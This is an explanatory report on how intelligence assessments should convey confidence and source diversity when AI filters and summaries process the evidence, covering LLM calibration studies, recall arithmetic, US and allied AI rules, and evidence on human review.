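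They tested this on 223 officials at the National War College, who read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. Each description gave a probability and a phrase about each part of confidence. All three parts affected the officials' views of at least some aspects of the decision. This is consistent with Irwin and Mandel's result, because the officials read a plain description of each part instead of a single word such as "moderate". In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public could also tell the parts apart.

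### What machine processing adds

Machine processing can affect all three parts. An estimate is less stable when no one knows what share of the relevant items the filter found, because the rejected items might change it. Circular reporting makes the evidence seem more reliable than it is. Analysts may also disagree less because they all read the same summary and missed whatever it left out.

The software may also supply its own confidence score, but that score applies only to the material the software was given. Suppose a filter passes 150 of 200,000 intercepted calls, and an analyst asks an LLM whether any of the 150 mentions a field hospital. The model may return a correct "no" with 95% confidence, but that figure does not cover the 199,850 calls the filter removed.

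Even as a measure of whether an answer is right, such scores are unreliable. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence a model states and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. A model that always states 90% but is right only 70% of the time scores:

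0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

Two models beat the human tester, but several with reasonable accuracy did worse than a random guesser who stated the right odds, such as someone who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and gave 50% as their confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, since another model's stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better.

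*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a worse result on a narrower task, guessing a writer's age. In five of six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so a high figure mostly reflected which model had answered. The paper cites a 2025 study that documented overconfidence in LLMs and later work that traces it to training methods that reward preferred answers.

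*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from mathematics. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its chance for each. They dropped 13 after an audit and let it try the rest. In pairs of one conjecture it settled and one it didn't, the model had given the settled one the higher chance about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

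A model can rank its answers correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. If answers it scores at 90% are right 30% of the time, and answers it scores at 80% are right 20% of the time, the ranking is correct but both scores are much too high. An agency could use the scores to decide which answers a person should check first, provided it has tested the scores on the same kind of task. It should not copy them into an assessment as analytic confidence.

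People are not well calibrated either. Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* (2025), analysed more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 national security officials and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident, although two minutes of training helped significantly. Overconfident officials may see no reason to question a model's 95% confidence estimate.

### What silence proves

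In the brigade example, H1 is a real withdrawal and H2, which starts at 10%, is a feigned one that covers an attack. Suppose that some source would report a forward field hospital with probability 0.5 under H2 and 0.05 under H1. The summary mentions no hospital. If r is the recall of the processing chain, the chance of H2 becomes:

P(H2 | silence) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.5r) ÷ [0.1 × (1 − 0.5r) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.05r)]

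If the chain passes everything, r is 1 and the chance falls from 10% to 5.5%. If r is 0.2, the chance falls only to 9.2%. The table adds a case in which the analyst looks for five such signs and sees none. This case assumes that the signs are independent and that the chain loses each one independently. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Recall | Chance of H2 if one sign is missing | Chance of H2 if five signs are missing |
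|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.36 | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.2 | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |

When five signs are missing, the chance of an attack is about 14 times as high at a recall of 0.2 as at a recall of 1. The missing signs are even weaker evidence against an attack if the chain loses them together. If one filter setting removes all five signs 80% of the time and none otherwise, the chance of an attack is 8.6%.

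Successful denial has the same effect as poor recall. If the adversary hides the hospital so well that a source would have only a 0.1 probability of reporting it under H2, the chance stays at 9.5% even with perfect recall.

Often the analyst doesn't know the filter's recall. If it is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1, the analyst can use the average, 0.6, which gives a 7.4% chance of H2. But testing the filter would move that estimate to either 5.5% or 9.2%, so the estimate is less stable than it looks. Untested recall should therefore lower confidence in any judgment that rests on the absence of evidence.

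Under the American probability terms, 5.5%, 7.4% and 9.2% are all "very unlikely", so the analyst has to explain the difference between them in the statement of confidence.

### What officials want to know about AI

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant study of how to explain AI's part in an assessment. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and officials, and then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials made decisions about election security using invented results from a plausible machine-learning classifier.

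The officials scrutinized these results much more than they normally scrutinize other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with outputs nobody could explain, and they wanted other sources to confirm those outputs. They generally trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain its cause. A few asked how developers had trained and tested the models, and one admitted knowing too little about AI to make a decision.

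Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a layered approach, in which the assessment itself stays readable and technical details are available on request. Analysts would start with figures such as error rates and recall, reduce them to the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine those into one rating of "statistical confidence". This rating would help them choose the probability term and the confidence statement.

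A single confidence rating is convenient for busy ministers, but it can hide the figure that matters most for detecting deception, which is recall, the share of relevant items that the filter finds. Suppose 20 of 10,000 calls are relevant. A filter that rejects every call is 99.8% accurate and perfectly consistent, but its recall is zero. Analysts should report recall separately whenever a judgment depends on something not appearing in the evidence.

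The exercise also had limits. The officials knew researchers were watching, the classifier was fictional, and the study excluded attacks on AI systems. Hughes and colleagues asked PHIA to write guidance on how to describe AI-related uncertainty and when to mention AI at all. It is unclear whether PHIA has done so, or whether anyone has repeated the exercise. The CIA was still working on the same problem in 2026. According to The Cipher Brief, one of the practical questions CIA analysts now face is how much confidence to attach to machine-generated insights.

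### Three ways to write it

A general notice, such as "AI tools contributed to this product", is easy to add. Most participants in the British study thought that final products would usually need no more than this. But once every analytic platform includes AI, the notice will appear on nearly everything, and readers won't learn from it which judgments to doubt. It may also make them distrust a report in which AI only corrected the spelling.

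A confidence statement is more useful when it names the inputs that software translated, filtered or summarized, and the ones a person checked. This takes longer to write, and Hughes and colleagues warn that too much detail can overload readers or lead them to give the tool extra weight. Analysts can limit the detail to the evidence behind the key judgments and put the rest in an annex. ICD 203 already directs analysts to describe gaps in their knowledge and how these affect the analysis, so such a statement fits existing practice.

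The third option is to cap confidence, for example at moderate until someone has read the originals. This gives analysts and managers a strong reason to read them. But a cap can be too strict, since one decisive document may justify high confidence whatever software found it. Readers who confuse confidence with likelihood may also think the lower rating means the probability has changed. Reading the cited originals also won't reveal evidence the filter removed.

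The best arrangement is probably the specific statement, with a cap for two kinds of judgment. If a judgment depends on a machine translation or summary, the cap would apply until someone reads the original. If it depends on silence, the cap would apply until someone has tested recall or searched the rejected items. A paragraph about the brigade might then read:

> The withdrawal is very unlikely (about 8%) to be cover for an attack. We have low confidence in this estimate. We have seen no report of a field hospital near the border, but software filtered 200,000 intercepted calls before we read any, and in a recent test it let through only 18 of 50 similar reports. A linguist has checked the three calls we cite, but nobody has yet searched the rejected calls for mentions of a hospital. Four news reports of departing tanks come from one website, so we count them as one source. The search and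 new satellite images could change this judgment by Thursday.

The paragraph gives the probability in words and figures and states the confidence level in a separate sentence. It includes the filter's test result because that determines how much weight the missing hospital report should carry. It leaves out the model's name and confidence score, which would not help the reader decide anything.

### Whether readers ignore caveats

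Explaining why an analyst is uncertain may work better than giving a confidence level alone. In Duke's first two experiments, with 275 and 796 people, readers did not correctly use confidence levels when they estimated ranges or decided whether to approve military operations. But in a third, with 510 people, explaining the source of the analyst's uncertainty brought readers' approval of an operation more into line with the stated confidence.

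Friedman and Zeckhauser's results suggest explaining confidence by how much further investigation could change the assessment. Officials' support for gathering more information averaged 5.19 on a seven-point scale when they read that the analysts largely agreed but that their assessment could change with further investigation, and 4.31 when they read that it was unlikely to change. The model paragraph therefore ends with what could change the judgment and when, which a minister can act on by waiting until Thursday.

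None of these experiments tested a caveat about machine filtering, and their participants had only short texts to read. A minister with forty pages to read in ten minutes may well skip such a caveat. The analyst can reduce this problem by adjusting the estimate for the filter's recall before writing it down, so that a reader who remembers only "about 8%" still has a figure that allows for the filter.

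## Rules and proposals for human review of assumptions and source diversity

Source diversity is the number of independent origins and kinds of collection behind a judgment. Somebody has to trace the sources to establish it. Otherwise, an analyst can't tell a minister, for example, that four news reports come from one website. American rules require analysts to describe their sources and state important assumptions, but none of the published rules clearly requires a person to count the origins or examine the assumptions built into the filter.

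### The American rules

ICD 203, ODNI's directive on analytic standards, comes closest to requiring human review of assumptions and source diversity. Under it, analysts should describe whatever affects the quality of their sources, including possible denial and deception. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. But the directive doesn't mention AI, and analysts can state only the assumptions they know about. They may not know, for example, that a filter drops most calls in one dialect.

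The directive also describes a source summary statement, in which the analyst assesses all the sources together and explains which ones matter most. This would be a good place to disclose that six reports share an origin, but such statements are only "strongly encouraged".

A companion directive, ICD 206, sets the rules for citing sources. In December 2024 ODNI added ICS 206-01, a standard for public and commercial data that also covers AI services, according to Federal News Network. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* reports that the standard explains how to cite generative AI and describe a source's credibility, and tells agencies to limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. Readers can tell from a citation to an AI service that a model was involved, but not whether it relied on ten sources or ten copies of one. Jason Barrett, who leads open-source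 work across the agencies, told GovCIO Media & Research in *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that more updates would have to follow.

The main rule on AI is ICD 505, which ODNI issued in January 2025 and later amended to reflect the new administration's executive orders. Besides the audits and tests described earlier, it contains these provisions:

- Personnel remain responsible and accountable for analysis that draws on AI.
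- Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark. They can omit the notice to protect operations, sources and methods, or security.
- Personnel must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace AI findings when appropriate.
- Agencies must keep AI inputs and outputs traceable as far as practicable.
- Where relevant, agencies must design AI so that personnel can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206.

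These provisions allow review but do not require it. An analyst has the right to reject a summary but does not have to read the underlying reports. The notice is also of limited use against deception, because a watermark on the 150 calls that passed a filter gives the analyst no information about the 199,850 that were removed.

Section 3334m of title 50 of the US Code, which congress.wiki reproduces, requires the Director of National Intelligence to set policies for documenting, auditing and monitoring AI models, and for testing whether someone could undermine their integrity. The intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another officer the director designates, is responsible for testing standards for common uses, including machine translation and object recognition. The law does not mention analysts reviewing sources.

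| Rule | Nearest requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 | State the assumptions an argument hinges on | Who looks for assumptions hidden in the software |
| ICD 206 and ICS 206-01 | Cite sources, including AI services | Whether anyone checks the cited items for a common origin |
| ICD 505 | Let people challenge AI output, and keep it traceable where practicable | Whether anyone reviews the output or sees what the filter rejected |
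| 50 U.S.C. 3334m | Set policies for testing and documenting models | What analysts must do |

### What changed in 2026

ICD 505 took some of its content from National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024 with a framework for managing AI risks. That framework barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum contains no comparable framework for protecting rights.

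The repeal probably leaves most of ICD 505 in force. The provisions on accountability, notice and challenge don't depend on the old memorandum, so ODNI can keep them unless it revises them. The risk-management provisions are less certain to survive, because they require agencies to adopt minimum practices from a document that no longer applies. Agencies could already waive those practices, as long as they reported each waiver to ODNI within three days.

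Free public tools may now be subject to the fewest rules. Only ICD 505's risk-management provisions apply to the exempt ones. Now that the old minimum practices are gone, the directive hardly constrains these tools, although other laws and policies still do.

The new memorandum ordered a replacement policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September, and directed agencies to update their own rules afterwards. It also called for standard methods of testing AI by early October. It is unclear whether either exists yet, and some of this material may be classified. ODNI is separately working on a framework and standards to speed up AI adoption, according to ExecutiveGov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology*. So officials still have a chance to add a rule about source diversity.

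The Department of Homeland Security loosened its rules on human review in an updated AI directive, which took effect in September 2026 and covers its intelligence offices. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the directive requires human oversight only when a use is "high impact", meaning roughly that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects. A summary that an analyst reads among other material could easily fall outside that definition.

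The Department of Homeland Security's updated AI policy still forbids arrests based solely on AI output, but it specifies that using AI for translation or transcription doesn't count as sole reliance. An officer could therefore arrest someone over a mistranslated message, as Israeli police did in 2017, without breaking this rule. The department's chief AI officer can also waive any requirement if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that a rule that includes a way to waive it is not a rule.

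The Pentagon has stricter rules for software. Its instruction, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified input. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety, and teams must record which models and versions they used. An intelligence agency could likewise treat machine summaries as unverified until someone has checked them against the originals.

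### British and NATO rules

Published allied rules on AI are mostly more general. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, call for clear human responsibility and for AI that people can understand and trace. JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, makes senior officers answerable for how their organizations use AI. Neither specifies how many independent origins an assessment needs.

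A more relevant practice is an older NATO scale, on which officers grade a source's reliability from A to F and a report's credibility from 1 to 6. A report gets a 1 only if other sources confirm it, so an officer who applies the scale properly has to ask whether those sources are independent. But the scale was designed for single reports, and a summary that merges forty of them has no obvious grade.

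An analyst could comply with every published rule above and still give a minister a judgment that rests on one planted article and an untested filter. Classified rules in any of these countries may require more.

### Proposals for closing the gap

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) makes the most specific proposal for changing ICD 203. McMahon, a senior intelligence analyst who wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard, would add a passage to the standard on objectivity. It would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence.

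McMahon deliberately limited the amendment to analysts' judgments and left out the mass of data that software processes beforehand. He reasoned that analysts often don't know when or how AI helped produce the material they read, so they can't reliably attest to it. But this leaves out the steps where a deception is most likely to go unnoticed. An analyst could explain his reasoning about the brigade well without knowing that his four news reports were copies.

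His tests for the tools themselves would help more. He argues that an AI tool should cite its sources, quote them exactly and separate facts from descriptions of them. If a surveillance team reports that a suspect drove through red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, the summary should include those details and not just state that he drove "evasively", because an analyst looking for incongruities needs them. The tool should also revise its findings if a later report establishes that somebody else was driving.

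McMahon also proposes creating a permanent working group on AI and analytic standards and holding a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine a future failure and work out what caused it. One committee would write scenarios in which analysts use an AI tool during a crisis, and another would look for ways the tool could mislead them. A deception would be an obvious scenario to include.

The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief calls for standards that cover the data fed into an AI tool, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a particular model. It also calls for agencies to build those standards into the software, and describes ICD 505 as a start. Recording prompts would expose some hidden assumptions. For example, a reviewer could see that an analyst had searched for signs of withdrawal but never for signs of attack. However, a record of the prompts would not show whether several sources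 share an origin.

Neither proposal would make anyone count origins or question the filter. A rule that did might read:

> For each key judgment, someone other than the author must record how many independent origins and kinds of collection support it, and which items nobody could trace. That person must also record what the software searched and rejected, and which assumption about the software, if wrong, would most change the judgment.

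### Measuring source diversity

A reviewer who follows such a rule first traces each item to its earliest known version and groups the items that share an origin. The simplest result is a count of the groups. It can mislead if nearly all the material belongs to one of them, so the reviewer can also calculate an effective number of origins:

Effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

Suppose 100 articles support a judgment. After tracing, 70 turn out to share one origin, and three others supply 10 each:

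1 ÷ (0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9

The analyst has 100 articles from four origins, but they are about as concentrated as if they came from two equal ones. The 0.52 is the probability that two articles picked at random, with the first put back before the second is picked, have the same origin. With four equal origins, that probability would be 0.25 and the effective number would be exactly four. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity.

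The reviewer will be unable to trace some items and should give a range for the effective number instead of guessing. For example, 40 of 100 articles might be known to come from the main origin and 10 from each of three others, with the remaining 30 untraced. The effective number is 1.9 if those 30 also come from the main origin and 5.2 if each has its own. A range this wide is a reason to keep tracing.

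Different kinds of collection matter because one successful deception can corrupt every source of the same kind. During the Second World War, Germany thought it had a network of spies in Britain. A German officer who counted the agents would have found many separate sources, but British intelligence controlled practically all of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that an adversary controls a service's agents in some country. Relying on four agents who agree is then hardly safer than relying on one, since all four reports could be false together. Adding a satellite image helps more, because the adversary would have to fool the satellite in a different way. If the chance of that is also 20%, and the two deceptions are independent, the chance that both sources mislead is 4%. The two are probably linked, since a coordinated deceiver would try to fool both. But even if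 an adversary who controls the agents has a 50% chance of fooling the satellite too, the chance that both mislead is 10%, half the original risk.

The reviewer can apply the formula to kinds of collection as well as to origins.

| Evidence for the judgment | Origins | Effective origins | Effective kinds of collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 articles with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 | 4 | 1.9 | 1 |
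| 100 reports, 25 from each of four agents | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| One agent's report, one intercept and one satellite image | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The same three items and 97 copies of one article | 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The last row shows a weakness of the measure. The 97 copies don't make the satellite image weaker evidence, yet they lower the effective number almost to one. The effective number describes how concentrated the pile is, which matters if a model has summarized the pile and gives more weight to repeated material. To judge how well supported a conclusion is, the reviewer should also look at the plain counts.

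The measure also doesn't capture quality. A clear photograph of the brigade in its home barracks may be worth more than five rumours from five towns. An adversary can also raise the number by planting a story in several places that seem unconnected.

For these reasons, a minimum score for publication would be a mistake. The sergeant's complaint about leaving ammunition behind has one origin and one kind of collection, and it may be the only true report in the file. A low score should lead analysts to look for a second source before they rely on the first, and to tell the reader if they can't find one.

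### Whether human review works

The most serious objection to any such rule is that people are bad at overseeing machines. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Worse, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers blame the human overseer.

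Later evidence partly supports him. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This suggests that reviewers add most when they have information the software lacks, such as that two agents are cousins.

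Review can also turn into a formality. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported on Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military disputed the report and said analysts had to examine targets independently.

Green's argument is strongest against rules that require a person to approve an output. It applies less to tracing, where the reviewer has to find and write down the earliest version of five reports rather than just sign a form. A reviewer could still invent the answers or ask a chatbot for them, so a supervisor would have to retrace a few at random.

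The reviewer should also be someone other than the author, because an analyst who has spent a week arguing that the brigade is leaving will be reluctant to discover that his evidence has one origin. Ideally, the reviewer should trace the sources before reading the conclusion. The experiments on over-reliance described earlier support this order, in which people form a view before they see the machine's.

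Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 draft assessments rest on a single hidden origin. Reviewers who catch 20% of them let 40 through, and reviewers who catch 80% let 10 through. The signed forms would look the same in both cases, but an agency could test its reviewers by giving them 30 old drafts whose sources it has already traced.

Green similarly wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public approval. Intelligence agencies can't publish much of it, but their existing reviews are a partial substitute. ODNI already requires every agency to evaluate a selection of its products against ICD 203 and report on the evaluation programme each year, and it prepares findings from its own reviews for Congress. Evaluators could also ask how many independent origins a judgment had and whether anyone searched the rejected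 items. That would probably be quicker than writing a new directive.

### The objection from speed

Reviews also take time. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the CIA, NSA and Defense Intelligence Agency are all changing how they work so they can adopt AI quickly. The White House wants the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay". The Cipher Brief piece favours stricter standards but warns that analysis is useless if it arrives too late, and that officials may turn to commercial services if the agencies can't keep up.

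The time review takes is a good argument against reviewing everything. Tracing five key items to their sources at 15 minutes each takes an hour and a quarter, and some items will take much longer. Software can shorten the job by grouping likely copies as they arrive, so a person checks only the groups behind a key judgment. The amount of review can also depend on the consequences of a wrong judgment.

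| Use of the assessment | Review before release | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Routine summary for other analysts | Software groups the copies | A person traces a random tenth |
| Urgent warning of an attack | None, but a label states that nobody has traced the sources | A person traces the key items within hours |
| Grounds for a strike or for boarding a ship | A second person traces the key items and searches the rejected ones | A person checks the result against later evidence |

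The report about the Chinese ship belongs in the last row. Officials found time to check it even with aircraft in the air, and the same check a few hours earlier would have avoided the scramble.

It makes sense to release urgent warnings before reviewing them, because a false alarm usually does less harm than an attack nobody expected. But corrections spread slowly, as the analysts in Dorton's study found when others had already adopted an AI's wrong number. A deceiver can also create the urgency by planting a report just before a deadline, so that nobody has time to trace it. Agencies that let analysts skip the review in an emergency should therefore require one afterward, and should record how often each source's reports arrive too late to check.
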